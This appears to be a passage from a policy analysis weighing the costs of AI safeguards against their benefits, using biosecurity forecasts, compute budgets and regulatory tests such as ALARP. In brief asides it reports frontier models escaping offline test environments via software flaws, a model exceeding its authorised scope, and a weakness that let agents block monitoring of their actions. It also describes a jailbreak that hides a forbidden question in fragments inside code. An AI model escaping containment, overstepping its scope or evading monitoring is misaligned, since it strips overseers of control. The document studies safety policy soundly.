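| RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes |
| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September | Yes |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved it |

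GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report. Anthropic also slowed some of its work, writing in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI has given few figures for the burden of its safeguards. It wrote in an August post that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much it spent. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out "a certain number of weeks" late, first because of the pause and then because the company took extra time to check that the launch was safe.

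Estimating what those weeks cost OpenAI would require knowing how much more it would have earned by selling Astra earlier and how it used its computers in the meantime. The company continued smaller-scale training and moved its safety research into the new secure environments first, so the computers were not all idle. OpenAI therefore probably lost less revenue and research time than it would have in a complete shutdown of the same length.

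Some of the delay occurred because OpenAI built safeguards late. It had to isolate its systems, extend its monitoring and test both while training was paused. A company that already had these protections would still have needed to investigate a break-in, but it could probably have resumed training sooner.

The September pause also benefited OpenAI. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company set up offline environments for training and evaluation, then had its strongest models try to break out. The models found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and used them to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, so other companies benefited too.

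The security of the result is less clear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in a separate review. One weakness could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

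Restricting who can use a model takes time and also makes the model less useful. OpenAI first gave Astra to a small group of organisations and planned to widen access once it was confident that the model could help defenders with less potential for misuse. Meanwhile, everyone outside the group went without a tool that could have found security flaws in their own software. The loss is greatest for the abilities that most worry the developer, because the skill that helps an attacker break into a system also helps its owner repair it.

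These pauses and restrictions applied to models that had already caused trouble or that OpenAI thought might have critical abilities. They show how much a developer can lose by stopping, but a developer of low-risk models should need to stop much less often.

### Testing and reporting

Testing a model before release is cheap compared with training it. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of tests would cost around $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. The estimate comes from one side of the dispute, since Wilson was an analyst at the Center for AI Policy and was arguing that Congress could require such tests. She called it back-of-the-napkin arithmetic and argued that the cost would be minor even if she was off by a significant factor. If the tests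 cost ten times as much, they would come to 1.2% of Gemini's training cost and 3% of GPT-4's.

Wilson's figure is probably too low for a thorough evaluation of a 2026 model. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 to people attacking one safeguard, which is 40% of Wilson's total. Those testers worked an estimated 4,720 hours, for an average of about $20 an hour. The rate was this low because Anthropic paid mainly for successful attacks and most attempts failed. A company that hired biosecurity or hacking experts by the hour would pay far more. Even so, a bill of several million dollars would be small compared with the $1 billion that training a model would cost by 2027, according to forecasts Wilson cites.

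The same bill could be decisive for a small developer. A fixed $235,000 is 0.12% of a $191 million training run but 23.5% of a $1 million one. This matters especially for low-risk models because many come from companies that spend much less on training. A rule that applies only above a certain training cost or level of ability would spare most of those companies.

Wilson's estimate also leaves out the time that staff spend on reports and reviews. Karnofsky helped to write Anthropic's public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which meant gathering information from many parts of the company. He found this useful because it showed where the weakest points were. Staff who wanted to loosen a safeguard also knew they would have to explain the change in the next update. Some of this paperwork is therefore part of the safeguard, but it often takes time that safety staff could spend on other things.

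### Concentrating the cost on risky tasks

Ozzie Gooen proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers keep expensive agents for the riskiest tasks. The savings depend on how many tasks that covers. Suppose safe treatment makes a task *m* times as expensive and a share *p* of tasks receives it. If all tasks normally cost the same, the total bill rises by *p* × (*m* − 1). In Gooen's example, 0.1% of tasks cost a hundred times as much, so the bill rises by 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. At 1% of tasks the bill roughly doubles, and at 5.5%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe sends for a closer look, it would be more than six times as high. Anthropic can afford to send that much traffic to a second check because the check costs far less than a hundred times a normal answer.

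The developer must also be able to tell which tasks are risky. In the same case, 0.1% of tasks are dangerous. If a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless tasks, false alarms outnumber correct flags by about ten to one, because nearly all tasks are harmless. The share of tasks receiving expensive treatment rises to about 1.1%, and the total cost rises by 108% instead of 10%. If the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless tasks, the cost rises by about 19%. In both cases, the 5% of dangerous tasks that the detector misses get no special treatment.

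Gooen suggests two ways to find the risky tasks. Some are fairly obvious, such as developing frontier models or moving a major company's database. Developers can also arrange work so that the dangerous steps happen in only a few places, much as a company gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and has everyone else send them requests. The second approach seems more promising because it depends less on a detector. An agent without access to the internet or the model weights needs less watching, whatever its task.

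Neither approach works well against people who disguise what they are doing. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question into fragments, hid them in harmless-looking code and told the model to reassemble them. Anyone who knows that only suspicious requests get expensive checks has a reason to make theirs look innocent.

A developer can also misjudge which of its work is dangerous. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, and the break-in came from an evaluation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. It still applies the safeguards selectively, but they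 cover a much larger share of its work and therefore cost more.

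## How can the costs be weighed against the benefits?

The simplest method is to put everything into money and subtract. For one safeguard in use for one year:

net benefit = (Δ*p* × *H*) + *V* − *C*

Here Δ*p* is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the yearly probability of harm, and *H* is the size of the harm. *V* is the safeguard's value for later models, for example because staff learn to run it before they need it. *C* is the cost, which should include staff time, delays and useful answers withheld from users, as well as the computing bill.

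The formula includes only how much a safeguard reduces risk, though people tend to argue about total risk, as in Greenblatt's guess of 50,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that cuts a yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.05% is worth more than one that cuts a risk from 1.5% to 1.4%.

Total risk still matters because the risk a model would pose without safeguards limits how much they can reduce it. If a model without safeguards has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, even a perfect safeguard can't lower the probability by more than that.

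### From a forecast to a sum of money

Biological weapons are a good test case because researchers have asked experts for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The institute asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI gained certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain protections.

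| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with protections | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the fall is from 1.25% to 0.4%, or 0.85 percentage points. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% and the 1.5% but omits the 1.25%, so a reader might wrongly calculate a fall of 1.1 points.

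In this survey, an epidemic means one that kills at least 100,000 people, so cutting the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 100,000).

Governments put a monetary value on preventing deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If a million people would each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million. At that value, preventing 850 deaths a year is worth about $12.1 billion annually.

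Estimating the costs requires a computing budget, and Anthropic published one in the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or $4.76 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic's latest classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing needed for an answer, which would be about $48 million a year.

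Comparing $48 million with $12.1 billion would be wrong because the experts were judging a much larger package. In their scenario, frontier developers keep their weights private and add safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The forecasts don't separate the effects of these protections. DNA screening might account for most of the fall, and no AI company could produce the rest alone.

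The example therefore needs several assumptions:

- One company's classifiers account for a tenth of the fall, or 0.085 percentage points. This figure is invented.
- Every epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, the minimum in the survey.
- The US value of a life applies to deaths anywhere in the world.
- Anthropic's spending on customers stays level for the rest of the year. It has been growing, so this is probably too low.
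- The 1% overhead, which Anthropic measured on Claude Opus 4, holds for all its models.
- Staff time, refused questions and the value for later models are all zero for now.

The classifiers then prevent 85 expected deaths a year, worth $1.21 billion. After subtracting $48 million, the net benefit is about $1.16 billion.

### Which input decides the result

Several of those inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table changes them one at a time.

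| Input | Starting value | Net benefit if ten times smaller | Net benefit if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly probability | 0.085 points | $73 million | $12.0 billion |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 | $73 million | $12.0 billion |
| Value of a life | $14.2 million | $73 million | $12.0 billion |
| Yearly cost | $48 million | $1.20 billion | $731 million |

No single change makes the result negative, but two together can. If the fall is a tenth as large and the cost is ten times as high, the classifiers produce a net loss of about $355 million a year.

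The first three rows match because the formula multiplies those inputs together, so an input matters more the further its true value could be from its starting value. The value of a life is fairly well established for Americans, although a figure based on what people in poorer countries can pay would be much lower. Deaths per epidemic can't be lower than 100,000 under the survey's definition, and the average is probably far higher. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used the record of natural epidemics to arrive at about 2.5 million deaths, which would multiply the benefit by 25.

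The cost could easily be several times $48 million. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, so the computers that run classifiers might otherwise be earning money. The company takes in nearly $7 for every dollar it spends on serving customers, and giving up 1% of its revenue would cost about $326 million a year. Staff time and blocked customers would add to that. The safeguard looks clearly worthwhile in 2026, but it would have been a close call with the technology of early 2025. Anthropic's first classifiers, which added 23.7% to computing costs, would have cost $1.13 billion in computing alone, leaving a net benefit of only about $80 million.

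The fall in probability is the input most likely to decide the result, because nobody has measured it and informed people disagree widely even about the total risk. In a later survey by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028. A quarter of the 77 forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. How much of that risk a classifier would remove is a further uncertainty.

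The formula can also give the smallest fall in the yearly probability of an epidemic that would justify a safeguard's cost. At $14.2 million a life, a $48 million safeguard must prevent 3.4 expected deaths a year. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the safeguard has to lower the yearly probability by about 0.0034 percentage points, or one in 30,000. That is 0.4% of the fall that the experts attributed to the whole package. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million, one in 750,000 is enough. The classifiers of early 2025 needed a fall of about one in 1,260 with 100,000 deaths and one in 31,000 with 2.5 million. A break-even figure is often more useful than a net benefit, because a reader can judge whether a safeguard achieves a fall of one in 30,000 without settling on an exact probability.

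### The same sum for a low-risk model

So far the example has assumed that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which a low-risk model would not do. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no significant benefit, even though the organisers had removed the biological safeguards from some of the models. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result, the median estimate of the probability of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This question also covered laboratory accidents and outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those of the earlier survey.

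Most of that 0.2% presumably has nothing to do with AI. To illustrate with invented fractions, suppose that AI accounts for a tenth of it and that one company's classifiers remove a tenth of AI's share. The 0.2% would then fall by 0.002 percentage points, preventing two expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $28 million. The classifiers cost $48 million, so their cost would exceed their benefit by about $19 million a year. They would still be worth running if the experience were worth more than $19 million for later models, or if the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, which would raise the benefit to $710 million.

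So a cheap classifier on a low-risk model is close to break-even under cautious assumptions, and its benefits far exceed its costs under average ones. A safeguard that costs a billion dollars a year isn't worth it under either set of assumptions, unless it provides hundreds of millions of dollars in benefits for later models.

The forecasts behind these calculations have a mixed record. In the first survey, most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists' team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the second survey, the median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the trial's main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. Experts may therefore underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate how much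 this helps an amateur at a laboratory bench. Overestimating that help makes safeguards on current models look more valuable than they are.

Forecasters also expect a clear signal if that changes. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030.

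Righetti reached similar figures by instead estimating each step an attacker would have to complete. The model covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. It multiplies the number of people with a given education by the shares who could make the virus, would try, and would not be stopped by the authorities, then by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic and the number of people it would kill. If AI made another 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make an influenza-like virus, and helped them plan an attack, the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million a life, that is about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

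Righetti's estimate is also very uncertain. The 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario is about 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000 and a similarly wide range. Some of the inputs may also be correlated. Expected deaths stay under 10,000 a year if graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10%, and under 33,000 if the share willing to attack rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. If better AI makes attacks both easier and more tempting, an estimate that changes only one of these inputs will be too low.

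### The company's sum and society's

A company that does this calculation for itself will get a different answer than a government would. The company pays for the computing and staff and loses sales, though its users bear some of the burden when its model refuses their questions. If an epidemic happens, nearly all the harm falls on other people.

Shareholders can lose no more than their investment in a company. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) points out that an AI-assisted pandemic could cause damages greater than the value of any single company. Reports put Anthropic's likely value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $1.42 trillion of harm at the US value of a life, slightly less than the company's likely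 value. One that killed 2.5 million would do $35.5 trillion of harm, and Anthropic could cover only about a twentieth of that even if it went bankrupt.

The company might also escape blame. An attacker could have used several models, a search engine and a textbook, and investigators might never find out which mattered. Suppose an epidemic that the classifiers could have prevented would have a 10% chance of destroying the company, at a loss of $1.5 trillion. If the classifiers reduce the annual risk of an epidemic by the original 0.085 percentage points, they save the company an expected $128 million a year.

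| Who is counting | Benefit if an epidemic kills 100,000 | Benefit if it kills 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1.21 billion | $30.2 billion |
| The company | $128 million | $128 million |

The company and society would both pay $48 million for classifiers. At $1.13 billion, the company would refuse, while society would narrowly approve in the first case and easily approve in the second. The gap between what society and the company would pay grows with the size of the catastrophe, because society's losses keep rising after the company has lost everything it has. Companies are therefore likely to adopt cheap safeguards without a law, and the case for a legal requirement is strongest for expensive ones.

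The 2023 paper is more optimistic about companies' incentives. It argues that people would almost certainly blame the makers of a model that helped cause a pandemic. It also argues that even open-source developers have strong reasons to add safeguards, because a single disaster could lead to extremely harsh regulation. If blame were certain, the company's expected saving would be $1.28 billion, enough to justify even the first classifiers. A government could therefore bring the two sums closer together by making misuse easier to trace, without prescribing a classifier. For example, it could require developers to keep logs.

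A company may also care about more than its shareholders' losses, and Anthropic says it does. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's prospectus for investors plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### The most safety per unit of cost

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky proposes instead that developers seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He doesn't value companies' profits for their own sake, but he thinks demanding huge sacrifices for modest gains takes safety staff away from more important work, encourages people to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and turns others against safety policies in general. He adds that this might change if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power.

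This rule divides the benefit by the cost instead of subtracting the cost from the benefit. The two methods can give different answers, as the invented figures below show. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and each measure works independently of the others.

| Invented measure | Cost | Value of harm prevented | Benefit per dollar | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that classifiers run on every channel | 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
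| Classifiers for weapons questions | 50 | 400 | 8 | 350 |
| Close monitoring of all agents | 600 | 1,200 | 2 | 600 |
| Three-month delay to each release | 1,000 | 700 | 0.7 | −300 |

Ranked by benefit per dollar, the check comes first and monitoring third, but they swap places when ranked by net benefit. If a company will spend only $100 million on safety, benefit per dollar is the better guide, because the check and the classifiers rank highest and the company couldn't afford monitoring anyway. But a company that stopped there because the remaining measures offered less benefit per dollar would forgo $600 million in net benefit from monitoring.

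Ranking measures by their ratio of benefit to cost can also lead a company to adopt too many. A company with $2 billion set aside for safety could work down the list and end up delaying its releases, at a loss of $300 million. It can avoid this by stopping when a dollar of cost buys less than a dollar of benefit. With that limit and enough money, the two rules lead to the same choices.

Karnofsky's rule has a practical advantage when probabilities are uncertain. Someone comparing two safeguards against biological attacks doesn't need to know how likely an attack is or what value to put on a life. If one safeguard prevents twice as many attacks as the other for the same money, it is better whether attacks are common or rare. This helps a developer decide which safeguard to adopt first, but not whether a low-risk model needs any. Comparing a safeguard against biological attacks with one against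 cyberattacks still requires estimating how likely each kind of attack is.

"Business pain" also leaves out harm to people outside the company. A classifier that wrongly refuses a few hundred chemists may hardly affect the company's revenue but could slow useful research a good deal. The ratio would understate the harm done by such a safeguard.

Leaving the most dangerous material out of a model's training data may have a very high ratio of benefit to cost. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* recommends having biosecurity experts identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death, so that developers can remove them. It claims that the only use of the models this would affect is future research in those fields. If so, the running cost would be close to zero, whereas a classifier has to check every conversation.

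### When developers trade this way

Developers may not choose safeguards by either rule. In its post on the safety-usefulness model, Redwood Research describes two situations in which they do pick the safeguards that reduce risk most for a given sacrifice. In one, the developer shares the values and beliefs of the people who want more safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some limit, and lets people who do care choose them. Valued employees who could threaten to quit might have this influence. They would naturally ask for the concessions that reduce risk most within that limit, and they can see from inside the company whether it keeps its word.

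Someone using this model also has to decide how to measure lost usefulness. Redwood Research suggests comparing the developer's speed with the speed it would reach if it ignored the risk altogether. A safeguard could then be counted as slowing all the company's work by, say, 20%. This measure would include delays that don't appear in a computing bill.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company answering to badly informed staff will do whatever calms them most cheaply. A company that needs approval from outside assessors will focus on what those assessors can defend to their own audience. Legislators have to choose safeguards in advance, partly based on what an inspector can verify, and companies lobby to change the text. In each case, a safeguard may be chosen because it is easy to explain or check, even though another would prevent more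 harm for the same money.

A law could avoid this by setting a limit on risk and letting companies find the cheapest way to stay under it. Redwood Research considers such a law implausible for the risk of AI takeover. It expects companies to impose risks so high that a government that believed the figures would take far more drastic action. It therefore thinks companies subject to a limit would probably produce inaccurate risk assessments. This objection is weaker for a low-risk model, whose true risk might be under the limit. But the developer would still have to prove that, which is hard, as the evidence on biological risk shows.

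### How large should the budget be?

Choosing safeguards by ratio leaves open how much to spend in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated this for society as a whole. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI development will go ahead and may kill everyone once, about a decade from now. People can consume their income or spend some of it on lowering that risk. At the best level of spending,

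*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *L*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The Greek letter η (eta) measures how well spending works, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, *L* is the ratio of the two, about 180. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending 1% more lowers it by only 0.01% of its size, so η is 0.01. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending nearly 1.8% of income every year. This calculation counts only people alive today.

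The full model gives larger figures. In its main case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, more than fifteen times what Anthropic spends on computing in a year.

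Jones's model can justify large spending on safety, but the best amount to spend was zero in a third of the simulations. This happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which Jones checks by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, times the number of years available, or 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the main case. The second is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, which is 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 3, and spending is worthwhile as long as it exceeds 1. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the right amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if spending were five times less effective.

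Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid an extinction risk of about 1%. They call current underinvestment in safety "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, and no available safeguard does that. Jones's estimate is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for the possibility that safety spending achieves little.

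Neither result justifies a particular safeguard on a particular model. A government could accept that 1% of GDP should go to AI safety and still reject classifiers for a low-risk chatbot, because the same money might prevent more harm if spent on research, DNA screening or the security of more dangerous models. Jones's strongest claim about companies is that AI laboratories impose "huge externalities", meaning large harms to people outside the business, so that leaving the decision to them almost certainly produces a bad outcome. He suggests studying, as one remedy, a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would raise money from every developer without requiring the same safeguards on every model.

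## Is weighing costs and benefits the right test when the worst case is a catastrophe?

The net-benefit formula needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst outcomes. Suppose a model without safeguards might enable an attack that kills 100,000 people. Experts' estimates of the yearly probability range from one in a million to one in 1,000, and they can't tell which end is closer to the truth. Assume for simplicity that classifiers would prevent every such attack and cost $48 million a year, roughly what Anthropic's might cost. At the US value of a life, the classifiers would be worth $1.4 million a year at the bottom of the range and $1.4 billion at the top. Their cost falls between these values, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to run them.

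Regulators and philosophers have proposed other tests for potential catastrophes. A government can set a fixed limit on risk, require each safeguard unless its cost far exceeds its benefit, or guard against the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is.

### A fixed limit on risk

Under a strict risk threshold, a developer may not go ahead while the estimated risk is above a stated limit, however much it would cost to reduce the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such limits in other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

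The hypothetical model would meet even the loosest of these limits only if its true risk were at the bottom of the experts' range. If the risk is one in 1,000, safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attacks to reduce it to one in a million. Safeguards that stopped 95% would leave a risk of one in 20,000, and the developer would have to withhold the model.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm directly. A capability threshold measures danger only indirectly, and a company may set one for an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting an equal one. A company that announces its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the developer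 chooses how to get under the limit, a law that sets a risk threshold also doesn't lock in this year's safeguards.

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. Redwood Research's worry about inaccurate assessments applies here too. A developer could put the risk from the invented model at one in a million while a critic put it at one in 1,000, and neither could prove the other wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make it harder for anyone to bias the total. That might make the estimates more trustworthy, but they would still be based on too little data.

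Somebody also has to choose the limit. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because its benefits may be unlike any other industry's, and think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary. Setting a fixed limit would then still require weighing costs and benefits, but at an earlier stage, before anyone knows which company's model will fail.

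It also matters whether a limit applies to each risk separately or to the total. US regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a government limited the risk from each AI model but not from all of them together, the total permitted risk would grow with every release.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter, which testers can check more reliably. Exceeding a risk threshold could still, for example, require a company to notify the regulator or run deeper tests. This seems right for the invented model. An automatic rule based on the highest risk estimate could ban a model that is 1,000 times safer than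 estimated, and one based on the lowest could approve a model that is 1,000 times more dangerous.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The key case, Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that a safety measure is required unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

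*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies this rule. It divides risks into three regions. The duties in the table also draw on HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen.

| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
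|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 for the public or 1 in 1,000 for workers | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and justify the result for the particular case |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow up-to-date good practice |

HSE treats the figures as guidelines. The invented model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Spread over about eight billion people, that is an annual risk of one in 80 million each, far inside the broadly acceptable region. A danger to everyone on Earth would have to cause about 8,000 expected deaths a year to leave that region. Limits on individual risk work well for a chemical plant, where the neighbours bear most of the danger, but they barely restrict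 activities that carry a small chance of a global disaster.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if the probability is above one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 100,000 deaths is one in 10 million a year. The invented model's risk is 10 times this limit at the bottom of its range and 10,000 times at the top. HSE derived its limit from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not be valid for very different risks, so applying it to an AI-assisted epidemic is speculative. Still, the limit for large accidents is more relevant to a possible mass killing than the limit for individual risk, since HSE says that public concern about a hazard often matters far more than individual risk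 in deciding what is unacceptable.

If a regulator judged the model unacceptable on these grounds, the developer could not release it without the classifiers and anything else needed to reduce the risk enough. In the tolerable region, whether the classifiers are required depends on what counts as gross disproportion. HSE has no formula, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors have used as a starting point. Costs can be up to twice the benefits before they are grossly disproportionate when the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times when it is high. The table shows the smallest yearly probability of an attack at which the classifiers would be required, first at their recent cost and then at the cost of Anthropic's first version.

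| Test | Classifiers at $48 million a year | Classifiers at $1.13 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at least equals cost | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,260 |
| Cost up to twice the benefit | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Cost up to ten times the benefit | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 12,600 |

Gross disproportion therefore favours safety by a factor of two to ten, which would change the answer for some models. The uncertainty about the risk matters much more, because the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

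A model in the broadly acceptable region could still need classifiers. HSE expects operators to meet the standard of good practice whatever the estimated risk, and to take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. If an official code for AI developers included classifiers, a low-risk model might need them without anyone weighing the costs and benefits. But the practice must be relevant to the danger. HSE thinks it would be unrealistic to make furniture factories use the clean-room technology of medicine factories, and a developer could say the same about weapons classifiers for a model with hardly any knowledge of biology. The developer could not object that it can't afford them. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, ignores whether an operator can afford a measure and holds large and small operators to the same standard.

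ALARP can also be more demanding in practice than in law. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the British government commissioned, found many costly measures that went far beyond what ALARP requires. Operators feared delay or damage to their reputations, so they rarely challenged regulators. One operator rejected a method of modular manufacturing that could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it assumed the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. The taskforce wants the government, instead of individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable, and the government has accepted all 47 of its recommendations in principle. AI developers would probably be at least as prone to this problem, because they have much less data than nuclear engineers to show that a measure is excessive.

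### Guarding against the worst outcome

When the probability of an accident is very uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. This is a form of the precautionary principle. The simple version of the principle tells regulators, when in doubt, to avoid steps that would create a risk of harm. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, objects in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the simple version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Withholding a model that could help researchers find a drug also creates a risk of harm. Sunstein (2003) calls the failure to consider regulation's own effects "system neglect".

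Sunstein takes a narrower rule, maximin, more seriously. Under maximin, a regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers it for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities, and gives AI as a possible example. In an illustration he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can tell how likely the bullet is, most people would choose B.

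The example works because the extra $50 hardly matters. Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions that make maximin reasonable: the probabilities are unknown or extremely uncertain, the chooser cares little about what the risky option could add, and its worst outcome is one people could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. For the invented model, 100,000 deaths is clearly unacceptable, and the probability is very uncertain, though not wholly unknown. How much there is to gain from taking the risk depends on the safeguard. Running the classifiers means giving up $48 million and a few useful answers, but withholding the model could mean giving up medical or scientific advances worth far more.

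Sunstein places similar limits on maximin. He sees serious problems with the rule if removing the worst case would impose high costs, create uncertain risks of its own, or eliminate large benefits, including what he calls "miracles", very large gains whose probability is just as hard to estimate. In his earlier article *Maximin* (2020), he concludes that it is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being.

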